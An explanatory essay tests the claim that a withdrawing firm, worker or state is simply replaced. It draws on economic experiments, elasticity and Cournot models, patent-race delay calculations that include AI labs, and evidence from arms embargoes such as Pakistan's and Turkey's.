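# Does someone else really do it? Testing the claim that a firm or worker who withdraws is simply replaced

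## The claim and where it is made

The substitution claim is that if one actor withdraws from an activity, others will do it instead and the outcome will be the same. Its everyday form is "if I don't do it, someone else will". People make it about work that they or their critics consider harmful, such as selling weapons, flying polluting routes or developing a dangerous technology. Economists who study it in the laboratory call it the "replacement excuse" or the "replacement logic".

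Governments use the claim to defend arms sales. Tony Blair, as British prime minister in 2002, and Boris Johnson, as foreign secretary in 2016, both argued that they could shut down Britain's defence industry but that someone else would then supply the arms (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman 2024, *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*). The Trump administration gave the same answer in 2019, after Congress voted to stop sending weapons to the Saudis and the Emiratis, according to Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth*.

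Employees use the claim to defend a job. In a teaching case from the Online Ethics Center, Gerald is considering a job in the pesticide industry. The argument for taking it is that other people will do the work anyway, so his refusal would make no difference. Another character, Bob, goes further and suggests that Gerald could take the job and do it badly, which might be better than leaving it to someone who would find deadlier pesticides.

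Frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable yet trained, make a similar argument to defend their work. They argue that if a careful lab stopped, its rivals would build equally capable systems anyway, and with less care.

These statements differ slightly. The British ministers were saying that a refusal would change nothing, whereas Bob and the labs are saying that it would make things worse, because the replacement would be a worse actor. Both assert that someone else would step in and that the replacement's actions would lead to a particular result. These two claims are easy to conflate, but the first can be true even if the second is false. For example, the chemist who takes a vacant post may be slower than the one who declined it, or much better.

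### The factual question and the moral one

Whether the outcome would be the same is an empirical question, and answering it does not settle the moral question of whether that would excuse taking part. Most people would condemn a hired killer even if the client had another killer ready to hire. An arms exporter who is wrong about being replaceable may still have another good defence of the sale.

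Philosophers have mostly argued about the moral half of the claim. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who joins a chemical weapons programme, wishes that it did not exist, and correctly points out that someone else would take the post. Glover replies that accepting may still have worse consequences overall than refusing, since the scientist might have done useful research elsewhere, and a refusal on principle might lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues. But on Glover's view, an act is not wrong if it makes no difference after all such side effects are counted, as *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College teaching notes on the paper, explains.

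Bernard Williams took the other side in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). His example is George, an unemployed chemist with small children and poor health, who opposes chemical warfare but hears of a job in a laboratory that works on it. If he declines, the job will certainly go to a man with no scruples and more zeal. Williams argues that a utilitarian, who looks only at consequences, must tell George to accept, and that this ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

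Both examples specify what would happen if the person refused. Glover's scientist is right about his replacement, and Williams stipulates that George's rival will get the job and push the research harder. This is legitimate in philosophy because it isolates the moral issue, but real chemists, ministers and chief executives have to guess what others would do. Evidence can improve their guesses, even if the moral dispute is left to philosophers.

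### Why the claim needs testing

The people who make the claim usually benefit if others believe it. The government keeps the contract, the employee keeps the salary and the lab keeps its competitive position. The claim is also easy to make and hard to refute on the spot, since nobody can observe what would have happened after a refusal. It may still be true, but a sincere assertion of it is weak evidence, even from somebody who knows the industry well.

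A spokeswoman for McKesson, the largest opioid distributor in the United States from 2006 to 2012, denied that the company had influenced the volume of opioids consumed, saying that any such suggestion reflected a misunderstanding of its role. Ziegler and colleagues cite this statement alongside research on another firm in the same market, Purdue Pharma, whose marketing campaign for OxyContin increased both sales and the associated overdose deaths. That research does not refute McKesson's claim, because the two firms did different jobs, but it does refute the general idea that no single firm affects the total in a big enough market.

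There is also experimental evidence that people use the excuse when it suits them. The best-known experiment, reported in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), let participants choose between money and the life of a mouse. Of those deciding alone, 45.9% were willing to have a mouse killed for €10, compared with 75.9% in a market where buyers and sellers bargained over the same harm. In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Armin Falk connected the result with the saying that if I don't buy or sell now, someone else will. Nora Szech added that the market made little difference for goods without moral relevance, because people have nothing to excuse there.

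This gap is striking, but it is poor evidence about the replacement excuse in particular. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main effect, but their further treatments suggested that it came from repetition. Participants in the original study had decided once when alone but repeatedly in the market, and deciding repeatedly wore down their restraint. The markets also allowed each person only one trade, so in any pair of active traders at least one could have reduced the total number of deals by refusing. The design therefore left little room for anyone to think, correctly, that a refusal would be pointless.

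Ziegler and colleagues built their own experiment around that gap. Every trade earned the traders money and cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, enough for four doses of measles vaccine. In one version of the market each participant could trade a single unit, in another up to three, and in the last as many as the whole market would bear. Only in that last version could the others pick up everything that a reluctant trader left. The researchers then looked at the least defensible trades, those with a tiny gain and a comparatively large harm:

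| Market | Could others make up for one person's refusal? | Share who tried to make the least defensible trades |
|---|---|---|
| One unit each | No | 16% |
| Up to three units each | No | 32% |
| No individual limit | Yes | 83% |

A few unscrupulous traders might have produced the last figure by taking every trade they could. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups solely of people with middling moral preferences, told them so, and found the same collapse. They also showed some participants selected results from earlier sessions to make them think that others were trading heavily, and these participants traded more. So believing they are replaceable does appear to make people trade more. It did not change their view of trading, which participants rated as about equally inappropriate in all three markets.

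Other research finds the excuse less powerful. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports experiments in which, when one participant passed up a selfish action, another could sometimes take it instead. The 2017 working paper of the same title reported that a possible replacement made people more selfish only when no social norm condemned the action. The published version is more guarded, and describes the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Such a limit is hard to reconcile with the vaccine markets, where people broke a norm they themselves endorsed, and it is still unclear exactly when the excuse works.

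A newer German study bears more directly on whether people use the excuse only when the facts support it. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,414 people to choose, among other things, between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that took just as long. The flight cost €85 and caused 180 kg of carbon dioxide emissions; the train cost €110 and caused 24 kg. For a random fifth of participants, one choice had real consequences. Choosing the flight could earn them €25, and choosing the train could trigger a donation that offset the difference in emissions. Some participants also read that the plane would leave anyway and that someone else might take their seat. The share choosing the flight was 5.5 percentage points higher among them than among those shown no statement. A similar statement about apples from New Zealand had no significant effect.

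Another group read nearly the opposite, that the plane would leave anyway and their seat might stay empty. This raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points, more than the sentence saying that somebody would replace them. Neutral information about the tickets alone had no significant effect on choices. Both sentences also raised participants' estimates of how many others would choose the flight, although Danzer and Holzmann had expected the one about the empty seat to lower them. They suspect that participants were adjusting their beliefs to fit what they wanted to do. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann 2026) reports a follow-up, which found that the effects could last and that correcting people's mistaken beliefs about others did not reliably undo them.

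None of this evidence can show whether the claim is true in a given industry. In the vaccine markets, replacement was possible because the experimenters wrote the rules that way. In the flight experiment, participants only read about it in a sentence on a screen. The claim may be true even when people adopt it as an excuse for bad reasons, and a minister who is too eager to use it may still be right in a particular case.

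In another of Holzmann's experiments, a first buyer could take up to two products, each of which caused emissions, and a second buyer could then take whatever was left. Total purchases were higher than in a market with a single buyer because the second buyers did take what the first had left. The first buyers mostly did not use their replaceability as an excuse to buy more.

People can also make the claim true by believing it. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a trader who expects everyone else to trade will be right if the others are callous, but also if they are reluctant and reason the same way. Each participant in such a market can truthfully say that refusing alone would achieve nothing, even though the trade would stop if they all refused. A test of the substitution claim therefore has to specify whether one actor or several are withdrawing.

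### The terms, with an example

A withdrawal occurs when a firm, state or worker stops or refuses an activity it could have continued, or when someone else removes it from that activity. The counterfactual is what would have happened had the actor chosen otherwise. If a company pulled out of a market, for example, the counterfactual is what would have happened had it stayed. The claim is hard to test because the counterfactual cannot be observed.

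Suppose ten people return their tickets for a flight a week before departure. If the flight has a long waiting list, ten other passengers take the seats. This is full substitution, in which others make up all or nearly all of the withdrawn activity. If the plane was already half empty, the ten seats stay empty and there is no substitution. If the airline resells six of them, substitution is partial. The substitution rate is the share of the withdrawn activity that others make up within a stated time, which is 0.6 in the last case.

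The example also shows why the outcome needs to be defined as carefully as the activity. Ten empty seats mean ten fewer passengers, but the plane burns almost as much fuel as before, so emissions barely fall that day. Over several years, "it makes no difference" may be false, because an airline that keeps flying empty seats has a reason to cut flights on the route. Danzer and Holzmann argue, against the excuses they tested, that lower demand for a harmful product can reduce the harm in the long run.

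The first step in judging such a claim is to state it fully: who would withdraw, from what, which outcome matters, and how long after the withdrawal to measure it. The second is to estimate how much of the activity others would make up, as a number or at least a range, because "someone else will" is compatible with almost any amount. No one can observe the counterfactual, so the estimate has to rely on comparable cases in which an actor did withdraw and others had the chance to step in. The third step is to check whether the conditions that made replacement easy or hard in those cases, such as rivals with spare capacity and the right skills, also hold in the case at hand. It is safe to apply the result to the minister's contract, the chemist's job or the lab's next model only after that check.

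## Turning the claim into a number that can be tested

A full statement of the claim must specify the actor, the outcome, the time of measurement, and whether others know about the withdrawal. The same event can have very different substitution rates depending on these choices, as a hypothetical example shows.

A company sells 100 tonnes of pesticide a year in a farming region, and one March it stops. Its rivals have already promised most of their stock to other customers, so by harvest they have sold the region's farmers only 10 tonnes more than they otherwise would have. Over the winter they add a production line, and the next season they sell an extra 90 tonnes. The substitution rate is 0.1 in the first season and 0.9 in the second, so it depends on the horizon, which is the time after a withdrawal at which the outcome is measured. A campaigner who says the withdrawal kept pesticide off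 the fields and an industry spokesman who says it changed almost nothing could both be quoting correct figures, but for different seasons.

People may also care about outcomes other than tonnes. If the rivals' product is twice as poisonous, 90 tonnes of it do as much damage as 180 tonnes of the old one. If the first company sold only to trained sprayers and its rivals sell to anyone, the quantity is almost the same, but untrained people can now use the pesticide. And if the farmers needed it for a locust swarm in the first summer, a delivery the following year doesn't replace it. Emissions from oil, for example, depend on the type of crude as well as the number of barrels. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) puts the emissions from a barrel of Canadian oil-sands crude, from the well to the exhaust pipe, at about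 650 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 520 kg for the average barrel. If average oil replaced every barrel from a closed oil-sands field, oil consumption would stay the same, but emissions from those barrels would fall by a fifth.

Who can step in also depends on who withdraws. If one salesman resigns, the pesticide company hires another and sells the same 100 tonnes. If the company leaves, its rivals can replace those sales, but nobody can if every manufacturer stops. The test also has to exclude companies that would have stopped anyway, such as one that closes an unprofitable plant, because their departure is no evidence of what a refusal would achieve.

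Publicity about a withdrawal may raise or lower the replacement rate. Rivals who hear a year in advance that a competitor will leave have time to build a new production line before it goes. Without notice, they react only when prices rise or the competitor's former customers start calling. But an announcement can also persuade others to leave.

### Markets with many sellers

Prest and colleagues point out that if a well in New Mexico produces one less barrel of oil, a producer elsewhere may pump half a barrel more in response, but no one can identify that half barrel. Because replacement can't be observed directly in a large market, economists work out the replacement rate from how sellers and buyers respond to prices.

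The measure they use is elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by one percent. Let Es be the elasticity of the other sellers' supply, and Ed the elasticity of demand without its minus sign. When a seller withdraws, there is less to go round and the price rises. Suppose it rises by x percent. The other sellers then offer Es·x percent more, and buyers take Ed·x percent less. The price stops rising when these two responses together close the gap that the withdrawal left. The part of the gap that the other sellers close is the substitution rate:

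substitution rate = Es·x / (Es·x + Ed·x) = Es / (Es + Ed)

Suppose one seller withdraws 90 tonnes from a market of 10,000 tonnes in which the elasticity of supply (Es) is 0.6 and the elasticity of demand (Ed) is 0.3. The price rises by about 1%, which leads the other sellers to supply about 60 more tonnes and buyers to purchase about 30 fewer. The other sellers therefore replace two thirds of the withdrawn amount, and the remaining third is lost. The formula holds only for small withdrawals, because a large one would move the price enough to change the elasticities.

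Substitution is complete only if buyers take the same amount at any price (Ed = 0) or other sellers can supply any amount without a price rise (infinite Es). Prest and colleagues, who derive the same formula for what they call market leakage, consider both conditions implausible for oil. Defenders of drilling in the United States, however, have long argued that foreign producers would replace every barrel. There is no substitution if other sellers cannot supply any more, or if buyers would stop buying rather than pay slightly more. When the two elasticities are equal, the substitution rate is one half.

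The formula does not include the size of the seller who leaves, so a small seller's withdrawal has the same substitution rate as a slightly larger one's. People often argue that they are too small to matter, but the amount lost is smaller only because they had less to withdraw.

Both elasticities usually grow with time, as sellers build new capacity and buyers find alternatives, so a longer horizon does not necessarily mean more substitution. For oil, *What is the effect of EU's fuel-tax cuts on Russia's oil income?* (2022) sets the highest plausible supply elasticity within a year at 0.1. At that value, a 50% price rise would add 5 million barrels a day, which would require measures including maximum output by the OPEC exporters and an end to sanctions on Iran and Venezuela. Drivers also adjust slowly, with a short-run demand elasticity of about 0.25 for petrol and half that for crude. The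 formula therefore gives a rate of at most 44% within the year, compared with 56% using the long-run averages that Prest and colleagues took from earlier research. The effect on price differs much more, as losing 1% of supply raises the price by over 4% in the short run and by about 1.3% in the long run.

In the Hotelling model of an exhaustible resource, the rate even falls to zero over time. Owners eventually extract everything they have, so a higher price can make them sell sooner but not sell more in total. Prest and colleagues regard the evidence for this model as weak, partly because cheap alternatives could leave some oil in the ground for good.

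Buyers can withdraw too. If a group of customers stops buying, the price falls, other customers buy more and sellers produce less. The other customers replace Ed/(Es + Ed) of the withdrawn purchases, or one third with the elasticities in the example. In that market, refusing to buy would reduce total sales by twice as much as refusing to sell the same amount. *Partners, Not Rivals*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, notes that people raise the replacement objection disproportionately against limits on fossil fuel production, even though policies that reduce demand have the same weakness.

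The formula also works for labour, with wages in place of prices. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses it to estimate how many jobs are added when one person joins an industry. If supply and demand are equally elastic, the answer is half a job, because the newcomer slightly lowers wages, so some workers go elsewhere and some employers hire more. The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone who leaves. It fails where something other than the wage fixes the number of jobs. A student who turns down a place at a medical school with a limited intake will be fully replaced from the waiting list, whereas a qualified doctor who quits may not be. At the other extreme, employers who hire everyone above a certain standard, and cannot find enough such people, have no one to replace a worker who leaves. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments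 are overblown*, argues that replacement is incomplete even at firms that do not hire this way, because of ordinary supply and demand.

The formula is only as accurate as the elasticities put into it, as a dispute over the Keystone XL pipeline showed. The proposed pipeline would have carried crude from the Canadian oil sands to the United States. The US State Department had in effect assumed that other producers would cut output by as much as Canada added, but Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions*, calculated that each extra Canadian barrel would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. Their calculation applies the same formula to a seller who enters the market, and it implies a substitution rate of 40%.

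The energy analyst Michael Levi, in *A New Keystone XL Paper is Probably Wrong*, objected that this result depended on a supply elasticity of 0.13, which Erickson and Lazarus had taken from a very steep part of one consultancy's cost curve. With an elasticity of 0.6, which they had also tried, the extra consumption fell by more than half, and the implied substitution rate rose to roughly 75%. Levi also doubted that the oil market works like a textbook market. If Saudi Arabia adjusts its output to hold the price at the level it wants, it will offset other producers' changes as a matter of policy, whatever its next barrel costs. He found it implausible that such producers would offset everything and even harder to believe that they would offset nothing, and he thought the figure was probably closer to the State Department's. In their reply, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) acknowledged the deep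 uncertainties. Their estimate of the pipeline's effect ranged from 0 to 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, depending on how much additional oil-sands production it caused.

### Markets with few sellers

When a market has only a few sellers, each can move the price, and each has a reason to limit its output, because producing more lowers the price of everything it already sells. Economists usually describe such a market with Augustin Cournot's model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. In the simplest version, the firms are identical, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and no firm has a capacity limit.

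Let M be the amount people would buy if the price equalled the cost of production. With n firms, each produces M/(n + 1) in equilibrium. If one leaves, the remaining n − 1 firms each produce M/n. Suppose M is 60 tonnes. Five firms make 10 tonnes each, or 50 in total. After one leaves, the other four make 12 each, or 48 in total, so they replace 8 of the 10 lost tonnes. With two firms, each makes 20. If one leaves, the other raises its output to 30, replacing only half of the lost 20.

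In general, the remaining firms replace (n − 1)/n of the output of the firm that leaves:

| Firms before the withdrawal | Share replaced | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

The departure raises the price, which makes extra output more profitable for the firms that remain. They do not fill the whole gap, because doing so would bring the price back to its old level. So even firms with no scruples and unlimited capacity have a commercial reason to leave part of it unfilled.

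Real firms often cannot expand freely. Daughety explains in *Cournot Competition* that a capacity limit caps a firm's response to its rivals. If each of the four remaining firms could make at most 11 tonnes, they would replace 4 of the lost 10 instead of 8, and if they were already running at full capacity they would replace none. Over a longer horizon, the higher price may attract a new firm. If it is identical to the one that left, output returns to 50 tonnes and substitution is full. The amount replaced therefore depends on how much spare capacity competitors have and how hard it is for a newcomer to start, as well as on the number of competitors.

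### Races to a discovery

Some activities produce a result that only has to appear once, such as a new drug or weapon. If several teams are trying, one will probably succeed eventually even if another withdraws. The useful measure is therefore delay, which is how much later the result arrives because of the withdrawal.

The standard model comes from research on patent races, which *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces to Loury in 1979 and to Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980. Each racer has a constant rate of success. A yearly rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance of succeeding in any year that starts without a winner. If the racers are independent, their rates add up, and the average wait for the first success is 1 divided by the total. A racer's chance of being first is its share of that total, as *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) sets out.

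Four racers with a rate of 0.1 per year each have a combined rate of 0.4, so the first finish takes 2.5 years on average. If one drops out, the combined rate falls to 0.3 and the average wait rises to 3.33 years, a delay of ten months. We can also calculate the delay from the chance that the racer who left would have won. That racer would have come first a quarter of the time, and the others would then have needed another 3.33 years on average. A quarter of 3.33 years is ten months.

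Losing a leader causes a longer delay. Suppose the yearly rates are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so that the average wait is again 2.5 years. Without the leader, the wait doubles to 5 years. But rivals can take on the leader's staff and equipment. If they absorb half of its capacity, the combined rate recovers to 0.3 and the wait is 3.33 years. Replacing half of the lost capacity therefore removes two thirds of the 2.5-year delay.

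| Race | Average wait | Chance of success within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rate 0.4: nobody leaves | 2.5 years | 33% | 98% |
| Combined rate 0.3: one of four equal racers leaves, or the leader leaves and half its capacity moves | 3.33 years | 26% | 95% |
| Combined rate 0.2: the leader leaves and none of its capacity moves | 5 years | 18% | 86% |

The reward for winning a race to a discovery is a poor measure of how much the winner contributed. The firm that gets there first may receive the whole value of the patent. *Distributional Competition* (2026), which analyses such races, contrasts this with the gain to society, which is only how much sooner the discovery came than it would have from a rival. This could be a few weeks, even for a famous invention, or many years if the rivals were far behind.

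The calculation makes two strong assumptions, that nobody's chances improve over time and that the racers don't learn from each other. If chances do improve, for example because research tools get better, a withdrawal causes less delay than the model implies. If the racers do learn from each other's publications, losing the leader also slows the rest, and the delay is longer. When rivals are following a leader along the same path, how far behind they are is a better measure of the delay. For AI companies, this is called the follower lag.

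### Rates above 1 and below 0

In the two market models, the substitution rate stays between 0 and 1 because the remaining sellers react only to the gap and the price. Real withdrawals can also change the competitors themselves, which can push the rate above 1. If the pesticide company sells its factory and customer list to a smaller rival, the rival may gain the scale to expand into places that neither firm could serve before. If it ends up selling 130 tonnes more than it otherwise would, the substitution rate is 1.3. A customer that cannot buy a product may also learn to make it and later sell it to others.

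The rate can also exceed 1 when the replacement does more harm per unit. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) describes this possibility in climate policy, where a leakage rate above 1 means that each ton of carbon dioxide cut locally causes more than a ton of emissions elsewhere. If a ban drives computers from a region with clean electricity to one that burns coal, emissions can rise even if the amount of computing stays the same.

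A rate below 0 means others reduce the activity too. If the pesticide company withdraws 100 tonnes and a rival responds by withdrawing 40, sales fall by 140 tonnes and the rate is −0.4. This can happen because the first withdrawal changes what customers or employees will tolerate, or because the rival was selling the pesticide only to keep up with the company.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on the second of these mechanisms. It argues that refraining from racing to build artificial general intelligence makes opponents substantially less likely to race, and that treating the race as inevitable may cause it. The paper takes no position on what to do if an opponent is certain to race regardless. Its argument therefore depends on how the opponent would respond, which the substitution claim takes for granted.

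A formal model suggests that knowing labs are in a race is not enough to predict whether rivals will slow down or speed up when one lab holds back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyses labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all of them. One lab's restraint makes its rivals more likely to win, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make extra speed more rewarding. With N equally placed labs, rivals respond to slight restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving lab would keep whether or not it won, and by speeding up if the prize is worth less. That multiple is 3 for three labs and 8 for four.

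### Four mistakes in reading the evidence

Total output can fall even when a replacement is found. In the 10,000-tonne market above, every customer of the departing seller could find a new supplier within a week, and total sales would still be 30 tonnes lower. Some of what the new suppliers deliver would otherwise have gone to other buyers, who drop out when the price rises. Likewise, a chemist who fills a vacancy may have left a similar laboratory, which now has a vacancy of its own. A new contract or a new hire is the easiest evidence of replacement to find, and people wrongly conclude from it that nothing has changed. The sign of this mistake is evidence that identifies the replacement but gives no figure for the total amount of work done or goods sold.

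Comparing the total before and after the withdrawal is better, but it can still mislead, because the total might have changed anyway. Suppose a market sells 1,000 tonnes a year, one firm supplying 100 of them leaves, and sales a year later are still 1,000. If sales in similar markets grew by 5% over that year, this one would probably have reached 1,050 had the firm stayed, so others have replaced only about half of the lost 100 tonnes, rather than all of it as the unchanged total suggests. In a shrinking market, the comparison understates replacement because it attributes to the withdrawal a decline that would have happened anyway. Any estimate based on a single series of figures, with nothing to compare it to, is open to these errors. The best remedy is a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researcher's control removes some actors and leaves similar ones in place.

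People also mistake a delay for no effect. In the race with four equal teams, a historian who checks only whether the discovery was made within ten years will almost certainly find that it was, whether or not one team dropped out, and will miss the ten-month delay. Anyone who cites an eventual success as proof that a withdrawal was pointless should be able to say when it would have come without the withdrawal. A delay of ten months may be decisive if the discovery is a weapon in wartime, even if it would be trivial for a new paint.

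Finally, an effect may be too small to see in the total. If a seller with 1% of a market leaves and others replace two thirds of its sales, the total falls by a third of one percent. Nobody will notice that in a market that rises and falls by 3% a year. But a third of the seller's sales are still lost, and the substitution rate is the same as it would be for a seller large enough to measure. Comparing the change with the whole market instead of with the amount withdrawn hides this loss. So does reporting "no significant effect" without saying how large an effect the data could have detected. If the plausible range for the substitution rate runs from 0 to 1, the study has not shown whether others replaced all, some or none of the sales.

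One person's withdrawal can matter on average even if it usually changes nothing, contrary to the related argument that markets do not react to one person at all. 80,000 Hours accepts that an employer may ignore a single extra applicant, but points out that if a thousand applicants have an effect, each has on average a thousandth of it. Suppose a factory cuts production only when orders have fallen by 1,000 crates, and then cuts it by 1,000. A customer who cancels one crate will usually change nothing, but has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the cut. The expected reduction is therefore about one crate, unless the customer knows how close the factory is to its threshold.

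## What arms buyers do when a supplier stops selling

The formulas for oil and pesticide treat one seller's goods as equal to another's, which is roughly true of rifles but far from true of fighter aircraft. An air force that has flown American jets for thirty years also owns American missiles, spare parts and simulators, and its mechanics know American engines. If the United States stops selling to such a country, another seller may well replace it, but the country can still end up with fewer aircraft, worse ones or a gap of several years.

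### Why changing suppliers is costly

Christian Catrina's *Arms Transfers and Dependence* (1988) lists what makes a country dependent on the states that arm it. *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), Elias Yousif's brief for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, adapts Catrina's list into five factors: threat; self-sufficiency; diversification; alternative suppliers; and parts, training and maintenance.

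A state that expects a war soon can hardly spend months retraining crews while aircraft wait for parts, but one with no serious enemy can take its time or go without. Self-sufficiency is how far a country's own factories can meet its needs, or soon could. Diversification, which means already buying from several suppliers, makes the loss of any one of them less harmful, but a mixed arsenal requires separate training, workshops and stores.

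A buyer may have few alternative suppliers even if many countries make the weapon. To switch, it has to be able to pay, which is harder if its old supplier was covering part of the bill with military aid. It and the new seller must be willing to deal with each other, and its forces must be able to convert to the new equipment. The weapons it already owns still need parts and maintenance from the old supplier, which may end this support if the buyer turns to one of that supplier's rivals. That could ground the existing fleet.

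These costs are low for small arms, which factories all over the world produce to a similar standard. In the Carnegie Council's *Slowing the Proliferation of Major Conventional Weapons with Jonathan D. Caverley* (2017), Jonathan Caverley of the US Naval War College describes small arms as basically a commodity. He considers the F-35, the newest American export fighter, much harder to produce than a nuclear weapon. Only three countries had built fighters of that generation by 2022. In the market formula, other sellers' supply of rifles is very elastic, while their supply of advanced fighters barely responds to a higher price within a few years.

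Buyers may be less likely to switch suppliers when a supplier withholds a single system than when it ends all arms sales. According to the Stimson Center brief, a full embargo may leave a buyer no choice but to look elsewhere, while a country that loses access to one weapon, or has to accept conditions on its use, has more reason to put up with the restriction.

Governments also defend arms sales as a source of influence over the buyer, while warning that the buyer will go elsewhere if they refuse. These arguments conflict because, as Stohl, Voss and Yousif (2023) point out in *Biden's New Policy*, a country that can easily switch suppliers has no reason to make concessions to keep one. A minister could reply that switching is possible but expensive, which would leave the supplier with some influence and some risk of losing the customer. But the minister would then be claiming only partial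 substitution, not the full substitution implied by the slogan.

### Pakistan and Turkey

The United States has armed Pakistan on and off since the country's founding in 1947. It repeatedly cut or suspended assistance, most notably after revelations about Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and after military coups. Arms supplies recovered when the two countries shared interests in Afghanistan, first after the Soviet invasion and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but later declined both times.

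China filled much of the gap when the United States suspended arms supplies to Pakistan. The Stimson Center brief finds notable spikes in Chinese deliveries during these suspensions, but throughout the Cold War China sent largely small arms, light weapons and other less advanced equipment. Only the Soviet Union could have matched American quality, and Pakistan bought almost nothing from it because changing sides in the Cold War was too difficult. China has begun to offer comparable systems only in recent years, including the JF-17 fighter, which it produces jointly with Pakistan. It therefore took decades to replace the quality of American weapons, though not to replace some of the quantity. Pakistan still values its American F-16 fighters, which it first obtained under President Reagan, and has made narrow concessions to Washington to keep them supplied.

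China has provided more than 40% of Pakistan's arms imports since the 1960s. That share does not measure how much of the suspended American supply China replaced, because China would have sold Pakistan weapons even without a suspension. The spikes in Chinese sales are better evidence, but the brief does not give their size.

Turkey had fewer other suppliers to turn to. The US Congress imposed an arms embargo in 1975, after Turkish forces occupied part of Cyprus, and Turkey was severely short of military supplies until the embargo ended in 1978. The United States cut supplies again over later disputes, especially about the Kurds. Turkey then bought overwhelmingly from other NATO members, and its purchases from American rivals did not rise dramatically. The other NATO members were not always willing to sell either. Several EU countries suspended arms exports to Turkey in 2019, after it attacked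 Kurdish groups in northern Syria.

The largest exception was Turkey's purchase of Russian S-400 air defence missiles, for which the United States removed it from the F-35 programme. Turkey threatened to buy Russian fighters, but it pressed the United States for more F-16s and left the Russian missiles inactive because it feared further sanctions and the loss of Western aircraft. It had good reason to stay with its American supplier, because it was the largest foreign operator of the F-16 and its industry helps to build and maintain the aircraft. In early 2023, more than three years after its removal from the programme, Turkey still had no substitute for the F-35 and was waiting for the F-16s.

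Turkey's most successful replacement for foreign suppliers was its own industry. The shortage of 1975–78 prompted investment in domestic arms production that continued after the embargo. Over the following decades, Turkey cut the share of its military equipment that it bought abroad from 70% to 30% and became a major exporter. Someone measuring the embargo's effect in 1978 would have seen the shortage but not the competitor that Turkey had become forty years later. Not all of this growth can be credited to the embargo, because later American cuts gave Turkey the same incentive, and nobody knows how much it would have invested anyway.

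Two cases cannot establish how often buyers switch. The brief presents them as illustrations, contains no statistical test and calls for large quantitative studies of what buyers do after American cuts. Both countries also had large stocks of American equipment, so switching was unusually expensive for them. A country buying its first fighter or drone would be freer to choose. The brief's funders, the Center for Civilians in Conflict and the Open Society Policy Center, may have welcomed its conclusion.

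Larger datasets show that supply relationships last. *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025) examined arms orders from 1950 to 2022 and found no consistent evidence that countries order fewer weapons from their existing suppliers after a change of leader, even in autocracies where one person held most of the power. Mehrl had expected a drop because new leaders often change alliances and trading partners. *Business as Usual* (Perlo-Freeman, 2021), a study of the eleven largest exporters, found that an established relationship was among the best predictors of future deliveries. Both results are consistent with switching being costly, but lasting political friendships could also explain them.

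### What embargoes do to the flow of arms

An embargo should leave a buyer with fewer replacement suppliers than a refusal by one country, because many sellers withdraw at once. The most informative study of where the weapons go instead is *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021). It looks at the neighbours of countries at war, because weapons for an embargoed state might enter through them.

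A country's arms imports may rise simply because a neighbour is at war. Bove and Böhmelt therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared changes in imports over time in countries whose neighbour was at war and under embargo with changes in countries whose neighbour was at war but not under embargo. If imports in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, any extra rise in the first group is due to the embargo. The data cover major weapons such as aircraft, tanks and missiles from 1960 to 2018, and include 3,287 yearly observations of countries next to a war. In 753 of these, the neighbour at war was under embargo.

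Countries next to an embargoed state imported over 70% more arms than expected from the comparison group. The standard error gives a range of about 30% to 125%, so it is much clearer that imports were higher than by how much. Direct deliveries to the embargoed states fell, and exporters who sold less to an embargoed state tended to sell more to its neighbours.

Smuggling across the border may explain why an embargoed state's neighbours buy more weapons. In 2005 the United Nations accused Rwanda and Uganda of routinely breaking the embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which both denied. But neighbours may also buy weapons because they fear the embargoed state, or because exporters who have lost a customer look for another one nearby. Bove and Böhmelt found that these neighbours were no more likely than others to become involved in wars between states. They also found evidence of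 the extra buying only where relations between the two countries were not hostile. That makes fear a less likely explanation, because a hostile neighbour would have the most to fear, but it does not rule out exporters looking for new customers.

The 70% figure is the increase in neighbouring countries' arms imports, not the substitution rate, which is the share of the embargoed country's lost imports that is replaced. Suppose an embargo deprives a country of 100 armoured vehicles a year, and its two neighbours each import 68 instead of their usual 40, a total of 56 extra. If all 56 cross the border into the embargoed country, the substitution rate is 0.56; if half do, it is 0.28; and if the neighbours keep them all, it is 0. Bove and Böhmelt acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the extra supply reaches the embargoed state, so the actual rate is unknown.

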